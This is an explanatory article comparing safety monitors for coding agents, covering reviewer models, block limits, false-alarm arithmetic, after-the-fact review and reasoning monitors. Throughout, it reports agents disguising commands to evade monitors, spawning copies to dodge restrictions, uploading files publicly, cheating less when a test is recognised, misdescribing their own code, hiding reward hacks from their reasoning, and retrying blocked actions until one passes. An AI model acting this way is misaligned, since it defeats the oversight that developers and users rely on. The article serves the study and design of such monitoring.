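Auto-review denied only seven of 720 requests, but that count doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. To measure mistakes, OpenAI used synthetic cases, and the reviewer caught 90.3% of the overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. Auto mode caught 83%, but it was tested on 52 real actions, so the two rates don't show which system is better.

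Another of OpenAI's results depends on what counts as harmful. Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic actions in which planted instructions led the agent to run hostile code, expose secrets or upload data. The figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the missed actions because it rated them as not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed. Some of those misses may therefore be errors in the test's labels.

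The two companies made different choices about when to consult the reviewer and what to give it.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without the reviewer | Reads and most edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox permits |
| Input from the user | Messages and standing instructions | Messages |
| Input from the agent | Most tool calls | Tool calls, their results and the agent's visible messages |
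| Limit on repeated blocks | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |

Under the Codex rules, `rm -r old_runs` would probably never reach the reviewer, because the folder is inside the project that the agent is allowed to edit. The sandbox would protect the rest of the user's disk but not the experiment results. Auto mode sends the deletion to its reviewer model but lets the agent overwrite most of the same files without review. In both systems, the reviewer's miss rate covers only the actions that the rules send to it. OpenAI therefore recommends other monitoring for actions inside the sandbox.

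Auto-review's model gets more context than auto mode's, including tool results, so it could determine whether job abc123 was on the list that the agent looked up. It can also make read-only checks, though it rarely does. However, it also has to read material that the agent or a hostile website wrote. Leaving that material out worked better in Anthropic's tests, but those used Anthropic's model and instructions, so the result might be different for OpenAI's.

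Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to test both systems with 720 attempts to hijack agents through planted instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, compared with 5.83% against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this difference comes from the agents themselves. Even without auto mode, only 0.09% of the attempts succeeded against the Claude models on average, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. The reviewer made a larger difference for OpenAI's model, where 19.03% succeeded without it. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these figures.

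Both companies report that their reviewers can be misled into approving harmful actions.

### Limits on repeated blocks

An agent usually keeps working after one of its actions is blocked. Anthropic designed auto mode this way so that a false alarm would lead to one retry instead of ending the session. But an agent that can retry may eventually propose a harmful action in a form that the reviewer allows. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, about 43% of agents that kept trying would succeed within three attempts.

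That illustration is pessimistic, because both companies tell the agent not to work around a block, and most agents probably change course. The reviewer's mistakes also aren't independent, since it judges each new attempt against the same request. Still, the possibility it illustrates is the reason for a limit.

Claude Code pauses auto mode after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and the user gets ordinary prompts again. One allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the session total. Codex counts blocks within a single turn (the work that follows one message from the user) and ends the turn when the count reaches its limit.

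Auto mode's false blocks can occur in clusters, as false alarms do with Apple's burst photographs. Anthropic's documentation says repeated blocks usually mean that the model lacks information about the user's systems. If it has no record that a company owns a certain storage server, for example, it may block every upload to that server. Harmless work can therefore reach the limit of three blocks in a row more often than it would if errors were independent. In that case, the false positive rate of 0.4% would produce three false blocks in a row about once in 16 million sets of three calls.

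Claude Code users can give the model the context it is missing by describing trusted servers and services in ordinary sentences, which Claude Code adds to the model's instructions. In Codex, a user can approve one exact action that the reviewer denied. The approval covers a single retry, so it can't turn into a broad permanent rule. The reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

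The limit on blocked actions has less effect when no user is present to respond. In March, Anthropic wrote that a session without a user would end when it reached the limit. The current documentation says that the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so reaching the limit no longer stops an unattended agent that keeps proposing harmful actions.

### Examples for a model to judge by

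A list can contain examples for a model to learn the boundary from, instead of patterns for software to match. Beno (2026) tested this in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* for Agent Approve, which sells a monitor for coding agents. Users choose rules such as "permanently deletes data", and a model estimates how likely each proposed action is to match each rule. Most of the models tested were decision models, which return probabilities and write no text.

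The test used 2,643 synthetic tool calls. Some were harmless but resembled harmful ones, such as a trial run that changes nothing or a note that quotes a deletion command. Each model judged every call twice, once with a one-sentence definition of each rule and once with examples and counterexamples added.

For Jev 1.14, a model from the company TypeSafe, the added examples raised recall from 89.3% to 98.2%. The share of harmless actions that it interrupted fell from 30.6% (77 of 252) to 4.8% (12 of 252). The examples improved both figures because they gave the model more information about where each rule stops applying, whereas moving a cut-off would have improved one figure and worsened the other.

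The 30.6% shows how quickly small error rates add up when a monitor applies many rules. With definitions alone, Jev wrongly matched a rule in only 2.49% of the cases where that rule didn't apply, but it checked every action against 23 rules that could block or interrupt the action. If the errors had been independent, 44% of harmless actions would have set off at least one of these rules. The actual share was lower, probably because several false matches fell on the same action or on actions that another rule had rightly flagged.

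Beno also replaced the names of commands, tools and files in the examples with general descriptions. Recall for the ten strongest models changed by at most half a percentage point, so they weren't just matching the listed names. Six weaker models lost between two and ten points, which suggests that they relied partly on recognising names. The examples therefore serve partly as a list to match against and partly as a guide to judgement, and stronger models depend less on the literal entries.

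These results probably overstate how well the method works. GPT-6 wrote the tool calls, and GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 supplied the labels. The same two models wrote the examples, though without seeing the cases or labels. The labels follow the detailed boundaries, so a model given only the short definition could be marked wrong for a reasonable but different reading of the rule. Still, on 16 scenarios written later, Jev's recall rose from 84.6% to 95.6%, and the number of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 15 to 4 out of 60.

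The main results also don't account for the user's request. The models classified whether a command permanently deletes data, not whether anyone wanted it deleted. A monitor that did this perfectly would flag `rm -r old_runs` even if the developer had asked for the deletion.

### A classifier trained on other text

*Parallax*, a design for monitoring agents, uses both fixed rules and a learned classifier. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) built a version that checks each action against written policies and 37 patterns for dangerous commands. A small trained classifier also examines many of the actions, and a language model handles some of the uncertain ones. To measure false alarms, Fokou tested the system on 50 harmless actions from ordinary development work.

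The rules and patterns blocked none of the 50 actions. With every check switched on, the system blocked 18, or 36%. The trained classifier blocked 14 of these, mostly file changes, emails and web requests, each with a confidence score of 1.00. The language model blocked the other four. It receives the action without the user's request or any of the conversation, so it could not determine what the four actions were for.

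The classifier had been 98.8% accurate on its own test set. But that set, like its training data, consisted of text that tried to hijack a language model and text that didn't. Emails and configuration files look different from both kinds, and Fokou blames this mismatch for the false alarms. The result is weak evidence about classifiers trained on agents' actions, but it shows that a classifier's test accuracy and confidence scores are unreliable guides to its performance on kinds of input that its developers didn't train it on.

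The rules wrongly blocked none of the 50 harmless actions tested, but this is weak evidence that they rarely make such errors. Even if they wrongly blocked one harmless action in 20, a test of 50 would find no errors about 8% of the time. The test is also far too small to show whether the rules improve on auto mode's 0.4% error rate. Fokou added rules and 17 of the patterns after early tests revealed gaps, so the share of attacks blocked in the final tests partly reflects how well the rules fit those tests.

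In the default setting, the system sends seven types of action straight to the language model, skipping the trained classifier. In this setting, it blocked 277 of 280 simulated attacks and none of the 50 harmless actions. The strictest setting blocked all 280 attacks. The three that got through in the default setting were ambiguous actions that the language model classified as acceptable, including the deletion of a temporary file.

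## How many alarms are real and what they cost

Attacks made up 280 of the 330 actions in Fokou's test. Dangerous actions are presumably rare in ordinary work, so even a good monitor may raise more false alarms than real ones.

### From error rates to precision

Precision depends on the base rate *b*, the false positive rate *f* and the recall *c*:

precision = *bc* / [*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Auto mode's published results for March 2026 give *c* = 83% and *f* = 0.4%. At three assumed base rates, a million actions would turn out as follows.

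| Dangerous actions | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |

The 83% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. This uncertainty greatly affects the estimated number of misses but hardly changes precision, which would stay between about 15% and 19% at a base rate of one in 1,000. Precision depends far more on the base rate, for which nobody has published a good estimate.

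A customer's block rate doesn't by itself show how often agents try something dangerous. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, have included a block since mid-May, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one false block, if errors are independent. Gusto's figure could therefore occur even if its agents almost never tried anything dangerous.

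High precision can be just as misleading. In the test by Ji and colleagues, which used deliberately ambiguous requests, auto mode blocked 27 unsafe actions and 22 safe ones, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Its precision was therefore 55%, more than three times the 17% in the table. But 142 of the 253 actions in the test (56%) were unsafe, so blocking actions at random would have given about the same precision.

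### A rule that is usually right and misses almost everything

Suppose a narrow rule that blocks a few disk-wiping commands catches 5% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks one in 100,000 harmless actions. Both figures are invented. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a million actions give these results.

| | Auto mode's rates | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions caught | 830 | 50 |
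| Dangerous actions missed | 170 | 950 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 3,996 | 10 |
| Precision | 17% | 83% |

A developer who saw only the alarms would trust the rule much more than the model, because five of every six blocks by the rule are justified and its 950 misses don't appear among the alarms. Precision measures the share of alarms that are real, so it doesn't show how far to trust the absence of an alarm.

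The rule and the model work well together. The rule adds at most ten wrong blocks to the model's 3,996, and it catches a disk wipe even if the model misclassifies something in the conversation as permission. But the rule reduces total misses only slightly, because it covers so few dangerous actions.

### What a mistake costs

Whether 17% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Let *W* be the cost of a wrong block, *L* the average loss when a dangerous action goes ahead, and *p* the precision. Blocking every flagged action is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or:

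*L*/*W* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

The loss has to be about five times the cost of a wrong block at a precision of 17%, and about 48 times at 2%.

A coding agent easily meets that condition, because a wrong block usually only forces a retry. If a retry takes half a minute, blocking saves time overall even at 2% precision, as long as the average dangerous action would waste more than 24 minutes. Deleting the developer's `old_runs` folder, which holds months of results, could waste far more. In one case inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

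Some wrong blocks cause more delay than a retry. An agent working overnight may give up on the task, and the developer then loses the night. Sending every alarm to a person also takes a lot of time. At a base rate of one in 1,000, auto mode's rates produce 4,826 alarms per million actions, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 400 hours.

A photo service with the same error rates, checking 100 million pictures of which 10,000 were abusive, would flag 8,300 abuse images and about 400,000 harmless pictures. If it closed the account behind every flagged picture and told the police, it would treat hundreds of thousands of people roughly as Google treated the father who had photographed his son for a doctor. A retry would not undo the police inquiry or the months without an email account.

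The same 0.4% error rate is therefore tolerable in a coding agent but not in a system that reports people automatically. The two cases differ both in the size of *W* and in whether the same person benefits from the monitor and bears its errors. A developer who loses half a minute to a wrong block also has their files protected by the monitor. Reporting abuse images protects children, but a wrong report harms an innocent stranger, so adding up losses on both sides can't settle what error rate is fair.

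Reducing the harm from misses can also help. UK AISI lists rolling back suspicious actions as one safeguard. If software keeps a copy of every deleted folder for a week, restoring a folder whose deletion the monitor missed takes a few minutes, so the developer can reasonably accept a monitor that blocks less. No similar remedy exists for a secret that an agent has already posted on a public website.

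### OpenAI's alarms after the fact

A monitor that reads sessions afterwards does not interrupt anyone. OpenAI runs one on the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, which was GPT-5.4 Thinking when the company described the system, reads everything the agent read, did and wrote, including its reasoning. It covers 99.9% of the agents' traffic, and most of the rest comes from unusual or local setups.

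In five months, the monitor checked tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. It raised none at the highest level. People review the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

With so few alerts, reviewers can read each one properly, and a false alarm only takes up their time. The monitor can also use the whole session, in which a series of harmless-looking steps may add up to something worse. But a half-hour delay is too long to prevent a folder from being deleted. This kind of review works best for finding and fixing patterns of misbehaviour, or for harm that develops slowly.

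The alerts have revealed agents that disguised commands to get past monitors, started other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet. In a stranger case, an automated process asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent eventually replied with instructions for whoever was asking, including one to delete a folder of security keys. The alert was right about what the agent wrote, but the agent's intent is disputed. OpenAI thought the reply looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack, while one reader thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop.

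### What no alarms can show

OpenAI has seen no sabotage or scheming (secretly working against its developers) in real use. How reassuring this is depends on the monitor's recall for such behaviour. If *n* sessions produce no top-level alarm and the monitor catches a share *c* of the sessions that deserve one, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below about:

3/(*nc*)

In 20 million sessions, for example, there were probably no more than about six of the worst cases if the monitor catches half of them. If it catches only 1%, there could have been 300. A large number of sessions can't make up for not knowing *c*, the share of the worst cases that the monitor catches.

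OpenAI's evidence on recall is that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported on their own, as well as cases they hadn't reported. This is weak evidence, because employees report what they happen to notice, and a careful saboteur would avoid being noticed. The deliberate tests would be better evidence if OpenAI published how many the monitor missed.

An audit that finds no problems can still miss severe ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that seen in cybersecurity incidents involving its models. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits.

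Tests can also mislead because the model recognises them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a chance to cheat on a task. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). If this holds more widely, tests that newer models recognise will underestimate the base rate. Recall is easier to measure without this effect, because testers can write the dangerous action themselves and insert it into a real session.

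Human reviewers can dismiss real alarms if they rely on the agent's explanation. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations made the alarms look like grader errors. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code and the alarms were right. A reviewer in a hurry would have recorded them as false positives, lowering the grader's measured precision even though the alarms were right. This is a good reason to show reviewers what the agent did before they read its account of it.

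### A model that monitors its own kind

Readers of OpenAI's account asked why anyone should trust a GPT model to report on agents that run on GPT models. If the agents were scheming, the monitor might be too, and could withhold its reports.

The company answers that its strongest models are currently the best monitors, and that it checks each session several times with different monitors, including older models. It also argues that the misbehaviour it finds is mostly an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to, which gives an agent no obvious reason to protect another agent.

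This is a reasonable answer for overeager agents. It is weaker for a scheming model, since the evidence that agents aren't scheming comes partly from the monitor itself. A monitor can also miss what an agent does without colluding with it, because two models with similar training may misjudge the same command. Older models from the same company probably share some of those mistakes. A competitor's model might be more independent, but few companies would want to send a competitor their staff's coding sessions.

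### Google's silent shortcuts

OpenAI's monitor relies partly on the agent's written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that training usually rewards a model for its final result and doesn't grade the reasoning directly. The reasoning can therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its output, such as an intention to cheat.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning too. A shortcut, or reward hack, earns a good score without doing the task as intended. Google measured the effects and published the figures in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

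| Over the training run | Change |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Counting those words as alarms would have suggested that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. A monitor that searched the reasoning for admissions could have caught at most 88.8% of the hacks at the start and 63.6% at the end, so its recall would have dropped without any change to the monitor.

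This was one small run, separate from any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to others. But Cheng's excerpt also mentions a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden when the penalty was applied. The model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

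Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that penalties for actions can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a violation earns an agent an extra reward *G*, and a monitor that detects it with probability *c* imposes a penalty *P*. The violation pays on average if:

*G* > *cP*

If the penalty is twice as large as the gain, the agent loses on average from violations that the monitor catches 83% of the time, but benefits from those it catches 20% of the time. Training then discourages the first kind and encourages the second. A larger penalty or a better monitor narrows the gap, but Baum doubts that this solves the underlying problem, because more training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor. The argument is theoretical, though Google's run suggests that the danger is real. It matters most where a violation helps the agent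 get a higher score.

Google could detect the silent hacks because it also examined the solutions. Anthropic also argues for using both kinds of monitor, because checking actions can catch a model that hides its intentions, and reading its reasoning can expose a bad intention behind an action that looks harmless.

The second kind may become less useful. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would do some of its reasoning outside the usual step-by-step text. The experts UK AISI interviewed disagree about whether such designs will become dominant and whether monitoring actions would be enough if they did.

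### Each check changes the odds for the next

Developers usually apply fixed rules first, then a model, and leave only a few cases to people. This order saves time and makes each later check's alarms more likely to be real, because the precision of one check becomes the base rate for the next.

The table shows what happens to 100,000 actions that the rules leave for auto mode's model to judge, again assuming that one in 1,000 is dangerous. The first three rows use Anthropic's published rates. The last row assumes that a person dismisses 90% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the real ones.

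| Stage | Harmless | Dangerous | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the model | 99,900 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the fast filter | 8,492 | 93 | 1.1% |
| Still flagged after reasoning | 400 | 83 | 17% |
| Confirmed by a person | 40 | 79 | 66% |

The person reads 483 cases instead of 100,000, and about one in six is real, which may also help them stay attentive. The testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands had been answering prompts that were nearly all harmless, and people who rarely find anything tend to stop looking. But no published test has compared the two situations.

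The drawback is that 21 of the 100 dangerous actions get through. The fast filter missed 7 of them. It flagged the other 14, but the later checks, which can only release what the filter stopped, let them through. If any check can block an action by itself, as a deny rule can, adding a check can only reduce the number of dangerous actions missed, but its false alarms add to those of the other checks.

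Most systems mix the two arrangements, and it is sensible to choose between them based on the stakes. When nobody can undo an action, it makes sense to let any single check block it. Anthropic goes further with sending code or secrets outside the company. Auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve this, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

An alarm can also trigger a warning instead of a block. Anthropic scans web pages, files and other tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them. If something looks suspicious, the software adds a note that the agent should treat the text with caution. A wrong note does little harm, so many more false alarms are acceptable here than in a check that stops work.

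### What to do with a confirmed case

A confirmed case from a coding agent is harder to reuse than a confirmed abuse image, whose hash can go straight onto a list. The exact command will seldom recur, so the developer has to write a broader entry and test it on ordinary sessions before using it. If the mistake was about consent, the case is more useful as an example for the model or as a reason to give it more information.

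Anthropic took the last approach after Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo shared a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

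A retest on only the known failures would reveal the improvement but not that 2%. If the old version missed 120 attacks in 1,000, the new one would catch 60 of those and miss about 18 of the 880 that the old one caught. Keeping some attacks back from the developers, as Apollo did, is also the only way to tell whether the monitor has improved or just learned the examples.

Confirmed alarms are also limited as training material because they include only actions that some monitor already caught. Training on more of them may reduce false alarms and improve the model's judgement of familiar cases, but it provides no examples of the actions that monitors missed. Reviewing random samples of permitted actions would find some of these, but very slowly. At auto mode's rates and a base rate of one in 1,000, a reviewer would have to read about 5,900 permitted actions to find one dangerous one. It is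 probably more efficient to start with users' complaints, planted attacks, and sessions on which two different monitors disagree.

A developer could also use confirmed cases to penalise the agent in training, but Google's result and Baum's argument are reasons for caution. The penalty may make the agent behave better, or it may remove only the kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor can detect, and the number of alarms falls either way. Correcting the tasks that reward misbehaviour avoids this problem, and Anthropic reports that it has renewed its efforts to do so. If a developer does train the agent on a monitor's alarms, a second monitor not used in the training can help show which has happened.
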